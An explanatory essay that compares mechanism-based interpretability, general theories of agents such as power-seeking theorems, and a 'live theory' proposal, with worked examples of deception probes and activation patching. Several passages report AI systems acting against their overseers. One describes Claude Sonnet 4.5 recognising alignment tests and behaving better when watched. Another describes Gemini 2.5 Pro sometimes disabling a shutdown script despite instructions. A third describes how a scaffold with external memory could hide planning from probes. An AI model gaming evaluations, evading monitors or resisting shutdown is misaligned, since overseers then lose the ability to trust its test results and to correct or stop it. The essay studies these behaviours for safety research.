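# Mechanism-Based and General Approaches to AI Safety Research, and Whether AI Makes Case-by-Case Work Scalable

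## What are the two approaches, and what third one is AI said to allow?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Researchers disagree about what kind of knowledge this requires. Some pursue general theory, which seeks results that hold for a wide class of agents, whatever those agents are made of. Agent foundations, the best-known programme of this kind, builds its theory of agents from decision theory, logic and probability. Other researchers do mechanism-based research, which explains and predicts a particular system's behaviour from its parts and how they interact.

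Since 2024, Sahil (who publishes under that one name), Matthew Farr and several colleagues have been developing a third proposal, critical of both camps. They think cheap AI labour now lets researchers fit an insight to each system directly, without first abstracting from all of them. This can be called scaled specificity. Sahil's research programme for it is called live theory.

### A deception test and a new model

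Suppose a team has a test that catches a language model lying. The model is a very large network of simple calculations. Its weights are the numbers that training sets, often billions of them, and they normally stay the same from one question to the next. Its activations are the numbers that the network computes on the way from one particular question to an answer. The team's test is a linear probe, a formula that takes the activations at some point in the network, multiplies each by a coefficient and adds up the results:

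s = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, and the team treats an answer as deceptive when s passes a threshold. The team collected many honest and dishonest answers and chose the coefficients c₁ to cₙ and the constant b that best told them apart.

If a new model has 5,000 activations at the relevant point where the old one had 4,000, the team can't compute the formula. Even if the numbers match, the seventeenth activation in the new model may have nothing to do with the seventeenth in the old one. The team has to find out whether lying leaves a similar trace in both models, and published results are mixed. *Rift* (2026) reports that probes from one family of models, working on a relative coding of the activations, detected lies in other families with scores of 0.87 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026),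 a probe trained on one type of deception scored 0.854 on another type in a model with 4 billion weights and only 0.222 in one with 27 billion.

A mechanism-based team would gather fresh examples of honest and dishonest answers for the new model, fit new coefficients, and then try to work out which parts of the network produce the signal. It might, for instance, suppress one part and check whether the model stops lying or only stops triggering the alarm. This is typical work in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs by examining and changing its internals. The team ends up with a test it understands for this model, but it may have to start over when the next model comes out.

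Someone working on general theory would see little point in rescuing the probe and would instead ask what deception is in any agent. They might define it (say, an agent deceives when it causes a false belief in another agent because that belief serves its goals) and try to prove under what conditions an agent has a reason to deceive. Such a proof doesn't refer to layers or activations, so a new model doesn't undermine it. But the proof is difficult to apply, because the team has to decide what counts as a belief or a goal inside this particular network, and the proof doesn't help with that.

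Sahil and Farr propose keeping a partly informal record of what the team has learned about deception, including what it tends to look like, which definitions suited which cases, and what fooled the old test. An AI system would combine this record with a description of each new model to produce a definition and a test for that model. People would still supply the insight, and Farr and colleagues say explicitly that they do not have autonomous AI scientists in mind.

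### Invariants, substrates and a cash register

An invariant is a property that stays the same across all the systems a theory covers. The angles of a flat triangle add up to 180 degrees whether it is drawn in chalk or cut from steel, so a geometer can ignore the material. A general theory of agents needs invariants of this sort, because if a property changes with what an agent is made of, the theorist has to take the material into account.

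In this debate, the material is called the substrate, meaning the layers that a computation runs on and that its analysis takes for granted, such as architecture, software and hardware. A network's architecture is the plan that determines which calculations it contains and how they connect. In *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC) Part 2*, Farr and colleagues provisionally define substrate as "the (programmable) environment in which a system is implemented" and, even more loosely, as the layer you don't have to think about.

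To make the idea precise, they use three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982 for analysing anything that processes information. Marr's example was a cash register. The computational level describes what the machine does, which is addition, with all its rules (the order in which the cashier enters the items doesn't change the total). The algorithmic level describes the method. A cash register works in base ten, though it could do the same sums in binary. The implementation level describes the physical parts, which are gears or, in a modern machine, chips.

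A language model fits the scheme reasonably well. Its task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its method is the transformer, an architecture that alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different places in the text, and simpler layers that process each place separately. The implementation is the hardware in a data centre. Farr and colleagues count both the method and the hardware as substrate, though they do not commit to Marr's strict separation. What counts as substrate also depends on what a person works on. Researchers who study weights take the architecture for granted, and people who design architectures take the chips for granted.

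An analysis that ignores the substrate can miss parts that a system needs to work. In a 1996 case that Farr and colleagues retell, Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a search that varies and recombines the best designs so far, to make a programmable chip tell two audio tones apart. The resulting design relied on some circuits that had no connection to the path between input and output but affected their neighbours through electromagnetic coupling. An engineer who read only the digital description of that chip would have called those circuits useless and removed them, and the chip would have stopped working.

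Their other example is hypothetical and closer to the case of the team with the probe. In it, probes reliably detect planning inside a model. A developer then puts the same model into a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated calls. The model can now write part of its plan in notes to an external memory, so the probes may find nothing, even though the model's weights haven't changed. The team in the opening case could therefore face the same problem with a new scaffold instead of a new model.

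In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme where Farr and Aditya Adiga were mentors, tried to make the definition exact. They split a substrate into four parts and explained them with a bank transfer. Alice wants to send Bob €500, and she can do it on a website, by telephone or by cheque. The *language* is the set of expressions the channel accepts, such as web form fields or spoken words. The *semantics map* assigns each expression its meaning, here a change in two balances. The *resource profile* covers time, fees and other limits, and the *observable interface* is what an auditor can see. A fraud detector that monitors only the web log will miss the same fraud committed by phone. Similarly, a probe on a language model's activations and the text of its answers are different interfaces, and a lie may be visible through only one of them.

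The definition helps specify where a safety test looks, but it leaves a large choice to whoever applies it. The team also proposed a measure of similarity that compares the sets of behaviour two substrates can produce. They tried it on two small networks that do the same arithmetic (add two numbers, divide by 59, keep the remainder) by different internal methods. The measure is 1 (identical) if "behaviour" means the final answer, but 0 (nothing in common) if it means the full list of scores from which each network picks its answer. Judging whether two systems are alike in this sense therefore requires first deciding which differences matter, and for a word like "deception" that decision is most of the problem.

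### Too much context, too little context

Farr and colleagues say that work tied to present systems has too much context. Their main example is mechanistic interpretability, which they describe as resting on the belief that researchers can break an AI system into causal parts and use those parts to build a precise explanation of what it does. In their view, this commits researchers to assuming that the structures they find will stay stable enough, as AI becomes more capable, for today's techniques to remain relevant, and that those structures are a reliable basis for claims about safety. A change of architecture threatens the first assumption, and the scaffold example threatens both.

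Agent foundations, by contrast, has too little context. Its abstractions describe intelligence in general, and getting from them to a prediction about any real system takes a lot of skilled human work. Sahil makes a related complaint that the search for "cores", "invariants" and "convergences" can only deal with the intersection of phenomena, the part that all the cases share. If the cases of deception that matter share very little, a theory of what they have in common will have little content.

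This account is a caricature in places, as its authors partly recognise. They concede that their case against general theory is less developed than their case against interpretability, and they name two research programmes, singular learning theory and causal incentives, that belong to neither camp. Interpretability also covers several kinds of work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, has separate sections for pragmatic work on particular safety tasks, ambitious work that aims at complete understanding, and automated work. The assumption of stable structure matters most to people who want their findings to last, and much less to someone who needs a monitor for one model this year. Farr's own position is milder than the slogan suggests. In the funding proposal *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, Farr denies that interpretability is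 worthless and asks how far anyone should trust it.

Farr and colleagues argue that, until now, an insight could be applied to many cases only if somebody first turned it into an abstraction and then filled in the details for each case. They say recent AI can easily adapt an insight to each case from a partly informal statement, which they call a theory-prompt, so applying it widely no longer depends on abstraction. If they are right, researchers had to choose between too much context and too little because of the tools they had, and better tools remove that choice.

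### Where the proposal came from

Sahil, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation long associated with agent foundations, set out the starting point in *Live Theory Part 0: Taking Intelligence Seriously*, a 2024 post edited from the transcript of a talk. Sahil complained that people picture either a future in which AI changes little or one in which superintelligence makes prediction hopeless, and skip the period in between, when moderately capable AI is cheap and everywhere. Sahil compared this with the telegraph era, when people could see the appeal of sending messages over long distances but hardly anyone foresaw that children might one day do all their schooling by video call.

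Farr's work on the threat side also began in 2024, in Sahil's project at AI Safety Camp, and continued from June to August at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. An early version, written with Chris Pang and Sahil, appeared as a poster at the Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference in Tokyo on 12 April 2025 and as a paper in its proceedings. Farr writes in *Retroactive funding for developing new substrate-flexible risk threat model*, a page on the funding site Manifund, that Aditya Prasad was the main co-author of an expanded version, that Farr presented it at the Odyssey 2025 conference, and that the training organisation BlueDot added it to its technical safety course.

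In late 2025 the argument appeared online in four parts as *Management of Substrate-sensitive AI capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, which began with criticism of interpretability and ended with live theory as the suggested solution. The 2026 posts on substrates followed. Most of the people involved belong to a group called Groundless, whose list of works also includes prototypes of AI-based interfaces. In an earlier funding application, also titled *MoSSAIC*, Farr described the arguments against the older approaches as "mostly conceptual at the moment". They drew on other researchers' experiments, which tested how networks hide or repair their internal workings but did not test live theory.

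### Better, transferable, affordable

People who argue about these positions often treat three separate questions as one: which knowledge is better, which transfers, and which researchers have the resources to obtain.

Knowledge is better when it explains, predicts or controls more of what one cares about, so which approach gives better knowledge depends on the task. A team that must soon decide whether to release a model will probably get more from a probe it has fitted and checked on that model than from a theorem about all agents. A team planning for systems that do not exist yet cannot use this method because it has no model to fit a probe to.

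A finding or fix from one system or setting transfers if it also holds in another. Even an excellent finding can fail to transfer, but the failure may matter less if a replacement is easy to make. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes moved from a small model to a larger one worked reasonably well on most datasets but poorly on those about code and language, and retraining them on the larger model easily fixed this.

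The two approaches also differ in how much work they take. If studying one system from scratch takes an amount of work m, making n systems safe this way takes n × m. A general theory takes some large amount T once, plus an amount a to apply it to each system, for a total of T + n × a. The complaint that interpretability has too much context is that its findings don't transfer, so m recurs with every new system. The complaint that agent foundations has too little context is mostly about a. A theorem about all agents holds for a new model if the model meets the theorem's conditions, but it takes a lot of expert work to find out whether it does and what follows.

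Live theory is essentially the claim that AI will make it easy to fit an informal insight to a new model. That could be true even if case-by-case knowledge gets no better and no probe transfers. An AI system that can do this fitting can presumably also help retrain a probe or apply a theorem, so m and a should fall too, which helps the rival approaches. Each fitted test also still has to work. If the team needs as many hours as before to check that the AI's new deception test catches real lies, most of the old work remains, however quickly the AI produced the test.

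## What do general theories of agents prove, and what does it take to apply them?

Many safety researchers expect capable AI systems to resist shutdown and gather resources whatever their goals are, since an agent that still exists and has money can do more towards almost any goal. This idea, usually called instrumental convergence, suits general theory well because it concerns agents with almost any goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of it into a theorem, and a small example illustrates most of the reasoning.

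### A fork with four end states

An agent must choose between two actions. Action A leads to a single end state, where the agent stays forever. Action B leads to a junction, from which the agent can move to any one of three other end states and stay there. Every state has a reward, a number for how good it is to be there at each step. The agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so its one step at the junction makes no difference and only the end state matters.

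Nobody knows the rewards, so draw each of them independently from the same continuous distribution, for instance uniformly between 0 and 1. All four end states then have the same chance of carrying the highest reward. Three of them lie behind B, so B is the best action 3 times in 4. If B leads to k end states instead of three, the probability is

P(B is best) = k/(k + 1)

With 99 end states behind B, A is best only one time in a hundred. This depends on the agent caring about the distant future. An agent that cares only about the next step compares A's end state with the junction, and each is better half the time.

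Turner and colleagues also define power. They take it to be how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions (a reward function is a complete assignment of rewards to states):

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward today. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and V* is the total reward, discounted by γ at each step, that the best policy collects from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent had no control over it. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. With uniform rewards, A's end state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of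 the highest of three draws. So B leads to more power, and it is also usually the best action.

The published theorem doesn't require rewards to be independent. Suppose the one end state behind A has a reward of 10 and the three behind B have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, so A is best. These four rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. A is best in the 6 where the 10 is behind A, and B is best in the other 18.

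The general proof works by swapping rewards. If an assignment of rewards makes A best, then swapping the reward of A's end state with that of one particular end state behind B makes B best. The swap never turns two different assignments into the same one, so at least as many assignments favour B as favour A. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. The argument works whenever the options behind B include a copy of the options behind A. This guarantee is weaker than 3 in 4, but it holds for far more complicated environments than a fork.

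This matters for safety because, if shutdown is treated as one end state among many, far-sighted optimal agents tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, where touching a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. For most reward functions it is best not to die immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's actual score.

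### What fails for a trained network

The theorem assumes that the agent's policy is optimal. Trained networks rarely have optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman ones usually don't. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe, which is very different from the situation of an AI agent browsing the web. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli narrowed these gaps by extending the result to many decision procedures that are not optimal, to environments that the agent sees only in part, and to unlimited numbers of options. The extended result requires that somebody can redirect the decision procedure to different outcomes by changing a parameter, such as a reward function.

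The environment also needs the right structure. If the agent can come back from A and then take B, a far-sighted agent loses nothing by visiting A first. Turner and colleagues point out that their result about average reward concerns where an optimal agent ends up, not the steps it takes to get there. For example, a robot may pass through the middle of a room without staying there. They also construct an environment in which moving towards more power is a detour for most reward functions.

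A more serious problem is that the proof assumes a symmetric spread of reward functions. It gives every rearrangement of the rewards the same weight, but developers choose data and rewards to get useful behaviour. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some arrangements may be likelier than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though this may be hard. The 2022 extension still counts rearrangements.

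The theorem and reinforcement learning also use "reward" differently. The agent in the theorem selects actions for the reward they bring, whereas reinforcement learning uses reward as a signal to change a network's weights after it has acted. A network trained this way might pursue reward, but it might equally have picked up habits that happened to earn reward, or some other goal. Turner has since written that the paper badly confuses the two, and considers its focus on optimal policies misleading for alignment, while remaining proud of the mathematics. *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), a post by Turner, lists "reward", "optimal" and "power-seeking" among many terms that encourage false conclusions about trained networks. Turner suggests thinking of an "optimal" network as one that further training updates no longer change, which makes it much less tempting to picture a perfect planner. The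 post also attributes much of the case for AI accidents to "subtle word games". One commenter agreed that the terms mislead but denied that the better arguments depend on them, since one can replace "reward" with "whatever training reinforced" and still have an argument. That seems fair for some arguments about AI risk, but it doesn't justify applying this theorem to a trained network, because the theorem assumes an agent that chooses by reward or by something that plays the same role.

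### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the theorem supports the fear behind it, even for agents that meet the assumptions. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims that people tend to conflate: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue power, and that many agents will pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control. Only the last would be a catastrophe, and it is much harder to establish than the others. Thorstad could use more money for many purposes, but he would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because he also cares about the welfare of others and the rule of law. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense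 of others.

Thorstad also objects to how the end states are counted. The result at the fork depends on how many end states lie behind each action, and the modeller chooses that number. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If five such states lie behind A, the best of the eight end states lies behind A with a probability of 5/8. By the same reasoning as before, most agents should now choose A and confine themselves to Dreamland.

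If this conclusion were right, it would provide an implausibly easy safety measure. The natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would regard five ways of counting sheep as more or less the same thing. But then the number of states was never a good reason to expect shutdown avoidance. This is probably the most damaging objection, since it doesn't depend on any view about how networks learn. A defender can still say, correctly, that an agent can do less after shutdown than before it. But getting a prediction from that requires knowing which differences between outcomes the agent cares about, and the theorem was supposed to make this unnecessary.

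Thorstad also questions whether the rearrangements bear on any actual agent. An agent that values A's end state at 10 goes to A. The 18 rearrangements in which B is better matter only if training could easily have produced one of them instead. Thorstad compares this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, valued at 1, and robbing her, valued at −100. Being able to swap the two numbers on paper doesn't show that Thorstad, with different parents, could easily have ended up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more arrangements that favor a wicked act, but doesn't make any of them much more likely.

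Thorstad (2024) calls the underlying problem designer neutrality in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of the argument. Theorems that assume almost nothing about designers can show, at most, that designers need to use some judgement. Thorstad also objects to the "wise fool", an agent clever enough to overpower humanity that researchers nevertheless model with very simple reinforcement learning.

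All this weakens the theorem as an argument for catastrophe, but it doesn't show that trained systems are safe. As evidence for optimism, Thorstad cites OpenAI's GPT-4o, which said it would not give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster and gave sensible moral reasons. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do over a long task with real resources.

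### Tarsney's partial defence

The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he drops the step-by-step rewards and considers an agent that moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events. The agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the final outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over those outcomes.

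If option B makes available every distribution over outcomes that option A does, and some others, an agent with randomly generated utilities is more likely to choose B. "Randomly generated" means that no outcome is favored in advance, no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The result applies fairly well to survival, because an agent that survives can usually get whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing. But most real choices close off some possibilities, so one set of options seldom contains all of another.

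Tarsney proves that no measure that ranks any two positions by power can predict what random agents choose in every case. Suppose an agent has two options, each leading to one of four outcomes. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and get the other three with equal probability. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the rest, prefers the first option, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Predicting which option an agent will take therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

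The prediction is stronger where nearly absolute power is within reach. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would be very well placed to achieve almost any set of goals, so most maximisers of expected utility would accept large sacrifices or risks to reach that position. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict little in a world with many powerful agents, where seizing power is dangerous and requires sacrifices. Tarsney also leaves open whether real AI systems will have anything like random goals. The result is therefore most useful for a scenario in which one system could dominate, but the mathematics can't settle whether that scenario is realistic.

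### Why application is expensive

Suppose a developer wants to use the theorem of Turner and colleagues to predict whether a new coding agent will resist shutdown. The developer would first have to define the states and decide which of them count as shutdown. Shutdown could mean ending one session or deleting the weights from every server. Then the developer would have to check that the available actions have the required structure and argue that training spreads goals over outcomes in a roughly symmetric way. They would have to repeat all of this for each new system. Worse, a developer who knew enough about the training to justify the symmetry assumption could probably predict a good deal about the agent's behaviour without the theorem.

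The biologist Richard Levins described a similar difficulty in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He argued that nobody can maximise a model's generality, realism and precision all at once. Some fisheries biologists gave up generality and made accurate short-term forecasts for particular populations. Other researchers wrote exact equations for predators and prey in general that left out much of the biology. Levins preferred to give up precision, using models that predict whether a quantity rises or falls but not by how much. The power-seeking theorem resembles the predator–prey equations, while a deception probe fitted to one language model is more like the fisheries forecasts.

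Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied in 1993 that this does not hold for all models. If a modeller adds a real cause to an equation, with a coefficient that may be zero, the new equation covers every case the old one did and others too. It is more general and more realistic, and its predictions can be just as exact. Turner and Tadepalli's extension is a good example from agent theory, since it includes optimal agents as a special case and adds agents closer to real ones.

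Levins also had practical reasons, which hold up better. A faithful model of an ecosystem would contain more quantities than anyone could measure and equations that nobody could solve, and even a solution would be too complicated for a person to understand. Scaled specificity could plausibly use cheap AI labour to help with the measuring and solving, but it is less clear that this labour would help people understand an answer with hundreds of terms.

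### The sorting analogy

Farr and colleagues use an example from computer science to show the work involved in applying a general theory. Programmers often compare algorithms by growth rate, which is how the number of steps increases with the length n of the input, regardless of the machine. Quicksort and mergesort, two standard ways of sorting a list, both have a growth rate of n log n, so doubling a long list slightly more than doubles the work. But a processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which Farr and colleagues say is about 300 times as fast as main memory. In their account, mergesort jumps between scattered places in memory and often needs data that isn't in the cache, whereas quicksort works through the list in order. The two algorithms therefore run at different speeds despite having the same growth rate, and skilled people have to adapt each one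 to the hardware. Engineers did the same on a larger scale when they rewrote algorithms for the graphics processors that made deep learning practical.

Some of the details are off. Quicksort takes n log n steps on average, but its work grows with n² in the worst case. Merging reads two sorted lists from front to back and writes a third in the same way, so it isn't really scattered. Mergesort's usual handicap is that it needs a second array, which uses more memory and so fills the cache sooner.

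The broader point still holds, and Anthony LaMarca and Richard Ladner gave better evidence for it in the 1990s in *The Influence of Caches on the Performance of Sorting*. They rearranged mergesort, quicksort and heapsort to make better use of the cache, and all three ran faster. A well-known trick in quicksort was to leave small pieces of the list unsorted and sort them all in a single pass at the end, which saves instructions. But by then the pieces have dropped out of the cache, so LaMarca and Ladner sorted each piece as soon as it appeared. A theory that leaves out the substrate can even rank algorithms wrongly. Radix sort's work grows only in proportion to n, so it should beat the n log n methods on long lists, but in LaMarca and Ladner's tests it used the cache so poorly that it lost to the efficient ones.

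Their work also counts against the lesson Farr and colleagues draw. For each algorithm, LaMarca and Ladner derived formulas that closely predict the number of cache misses. These formulas are still general theory, because they include features of the substrate, such as cache size, as variables. Once somebody has found the right variables, applying the formula to a new machine is easy and needs neither trial and error nor an AI system. But in AI safety, nobody has a comparably short list of variables for deception or resistance to shutdown.

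### The complaint that nobody applies it

Computer scientists test their theories of sorting on computers. In a 2026 forum discussion, a commenter who had lectured on agent foundations in Tokyo complained that the field had not caught up with deep learning. If its theories hold for any agent, the commenter argued, researchers should likewise be able to apply them to current language models. They could ask whether ChatGPT chooses by functional decision theory, under which an agent treats its decision as the output of a procedure that other agents may also be running. Or they could ask whether Gemini revises its beliefs according to infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses cannot describe the whole world.

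Instead, the commenter said, researchers had mostly just asked the models what they would do in puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor decides whether to put money in a box based on its forecast of the player's choice. Asking such questions doesn't require a mathematical theory of agency. The commenter thought it would be worth finding out whether the theories work on these models and, if they don't, why.

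Another participant in the discussion replied that agent foundations is meant for superintelligence, which nobody can experiment on yet. Someone else agreed that theory matters but thought that future systems will probably resemble present ones, so studying today's models helps show which kinds of agent a theory needs to cover. The same participant was sceptical of any approach that makes claims about all minds. One practical suggestion was to attempt an agent-foundations analysis of one of DeepSeek's models, because so much about them is public.

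Nobody has tested these theories on superintelligent systems, which they are ultimately for, because none exist yet, but that is no reason not to test them on existing systems. If a theory covers every agent, either it covers a language model working through a long task, or the model fails one of the theory's conditions and researchers should be able to name which. Finding out is difficult because, as with the general definition of deception, researchers must first identify the model's beliefs, which requires looking inside the network.

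## Why study the mechanisms of particular AI systems, and what has it yielded?

Mechanism-based researchers would look inside a network even if no theory of agents required it, because they think it is useful to know how a particular system produces its behaviour, whether or not this leads to a general theory. Philosophers of science argued for this view long before language models existed.

### Mechanisms and laws

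In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued that biologists explain events by describing mechanisms, and rarely by deriving them from laws of nature, as many twentieth-century philosophers thought an explanation must. The paper defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing condition. For example, when neuroscientists explain how one nerve cell signals to the next, they describe parts such as membranes and receptors, what each part does, and in what order.

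Transformers contain a mechanism that fits this definition well. If a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later has "Harry" again, a language model will usually predict "Potter". This prediction depends largely on two attention heads, which are units that select earlier tokens and bring information from them to the current one. A previous-token head adds to each token some information about the token before it, so the activations at "Potter" also represent "Harry". In a later layer, a copying head at the second "Harry" uses this information to find "Potter", the token that came after the first "Harry", and raises its score as the next token. The heads are the entities, and their activities are adding, matching and copying. Their order is also part of the mechanism, because the copying head would have nothing to match if it came first.

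Nancy Cartwright argued in *The Dappled World* (1999) that laws themselves depend on suitable arrangements. Physicists can predict very accurately where a coin will land if they drop it in a vacuum, but not where a banknote will land when the wind blows it across a city square, although gravity acts on both. Cartwright thinks it goes beyond the evidence to reply, as people usually do, that the same laws govern the banknote and the calculation is just too hard. Physicists have confirmed their laws inside what she calls nomological machines, arrangements that are stable and shielded enough to behave regularly, and she sees no good reason to assume the laws hold everywhere else.

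Someone who agrees with Cartwright would expect a regularity in language models to hold only for a certain architecture, kind of training and scaffold. But the same argument applies to mechanisms, which also need the right surroundings. For example, the planning probe stops working once a model can write notes to an external memory.

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) makes the opposition between laws and mechanisms much less sharp. For Woodward, a generalisation can explain something if it would still hold under at least some interventions, and this invariance comes in degrees. The rule that a particular spring stretches by 1 cm for every 2 newtons of force is much more than a coincidence, although it isn't a law of nature. An engineer can use it to predict correctly how far the spring will stretch under 4 or 6 newtons, but it fails once a load is heavy enough to bend the spring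 out of shape.

In Woodward's terms, a general law holds under more changes than a description of one mechanism does. The formulas for cache misses in sorting still hold on a different processor, while a deception probe may not work on a different model. A finding that holds only in a narrow range can still be valuable to someone who knows the range. Farr and colleagues object that interpretability assumes stable structure. Woodward's account suggests a fairer objection, which is that interpretability researchers often can't say which changes a structure would persist through. They need to be able to say this, though the structure doesn't have to be permanent.

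### Activation patching

Woodward's test for a cause is to intervene on one thing and see whether another changes. Activation patching, a standard method of mechanistic interpretability, applies this test inside a network. For example, researchers can use it to find which part of a model supplies the answer when the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris".

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and save its activations. This is the clean run.
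2. Run it on a sentence with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in the city of". This is the corrupted run.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace the activations of one component, such as one attention head, with the ones it had in the clean run.
4. Let the rest of the network finish its calculation and see how far the answer has moved towards "Paris".

The model gives every possible next token a score, so a convenient measure is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". Say this difference is 5 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. After the researchers patch one head, it is 3. The share of the behaviour that this head restores is

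(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (3 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 6/8 = 75%

If patching some other head leaves the difference at −3, that head restores 0%.

These percentages are easy to misread because they don't have to add up to 100. If one head finds the city and passes it on to another, patching either of them may restore 75%. If the answer requires both heads at once, patching either one alone restores nothing, even though patching both restores everything. Researchers therefore also copy activations from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run to see what breaks. When two heads are both necessary, replacing the activations of either one is enough to break the answer.

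The result also depends on the choice of sentences, because patching only finds the components that account for the difference between two runs. The correct answer to both sentences is a city, so any component that makes the model answer with a city rather than another kind of word does the same thing in both runs. Patching that component changes nothing, so it scores 0%, even though the model couldn't answer properly without it.

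With patience, researchers can piece together a whole mechanism this way. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer "Mary" to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others reduce attention to the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name. This is a mechanism much as Machamer, Darden and Craver define it, but it only explains how a very small model, already three years old, completes one type of sentence.

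### The evaluation-awareness case

One of the most useful results for safety required far less detail. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it ran its existing alignment tests on the model to check whether it would misbehave when it had the chance. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action. The results therefore measured how well the model recognised tests and gave little evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

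Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this by steering, which means adding or subtracting a fixed list of numbers while the model runs. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes the method in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt along the lines of "you're in a test" and on another like "you are talking to a real user". The difference between the two is the steering vector:

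v = a(test) − a(real user)

They then subtracted a multiple of v from the activations a while the model took the alignment tests:

a′ = a − αv

Here α sets the strength. With this change, the measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

The model's true rate of misbehaviour might be higher than 8%, since Google DeepMind describes the steering as only a partial fix. It might also be lower, since subtracting v could have damaged the model's judgement in some way unrelated to tests. One can check for this by steering with random vectors of the same size and seeing whether misbehaviour rises as much. Several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't make it blackmail anyone more often, so what the model says about being in a test is a poor guide to how far the steering has worked. Still, the experiment gave Anthropic good reason not to trust the 0%.

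The team had found a relationship that holds under a certain intervention on a certain model, which is closer to Woodward's rule for the spring. It had not found a mechanism by the standard of Machamer, Darden and Craver, since nobody had to work out which parts of the network recognise a test or how those parts affect its decisions.

### Google DeepMind's change of aim

Nanda's team gave the Sonnet case as one of its main examples in December 2025, when it announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team had hoped to turn all of a model's calculations into something people could follow. It now works on whatever seems most likely to help with safety and judges its progress by tasks it can test on current models.

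Part of the reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, on which the team had spent much of 2024. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a recognisable concept. They usually score a sparse autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilds the original activations. The team improved these scores but didn't know what a given score meant for understanding the model, and some error always remained.

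The researchers had predicted that deception probes and similar classifiers would work better on unfamiliar data if they used these features instead of raw activations, but when they tested this, it mostly turned out to be false. Sparse autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. For example, researchers used them to discover that models have an internal signal for whether they can recall facts about a person or place. But when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, as in the Sonnet case, simple probes and steering vectors tend to do better.

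Google DeepMind also lists obstacles that more effort may not remove. Networks store more features than they have activations by overlapping the features, sometimes across several layers. Models increasingly work over long texts with many calls to outside tools, so a full explanation would have to cover far more than one pass through the network. Networks can also compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes experiments like patching harder to interpret. Networks designed to be understandable remain too expensive at the size of leading models.

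At the same time, models had begun to do things worth explaining for their own sake, and some of these have simple explanations. In one of the team's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through a list of maths problems after a warning that it would shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, without examining its activations, and found that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and shut down. When they added to the instructions that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. Without this explanation, anyone who knew the power-seeking theorem might have taken the original behaviour as confirmation of it.

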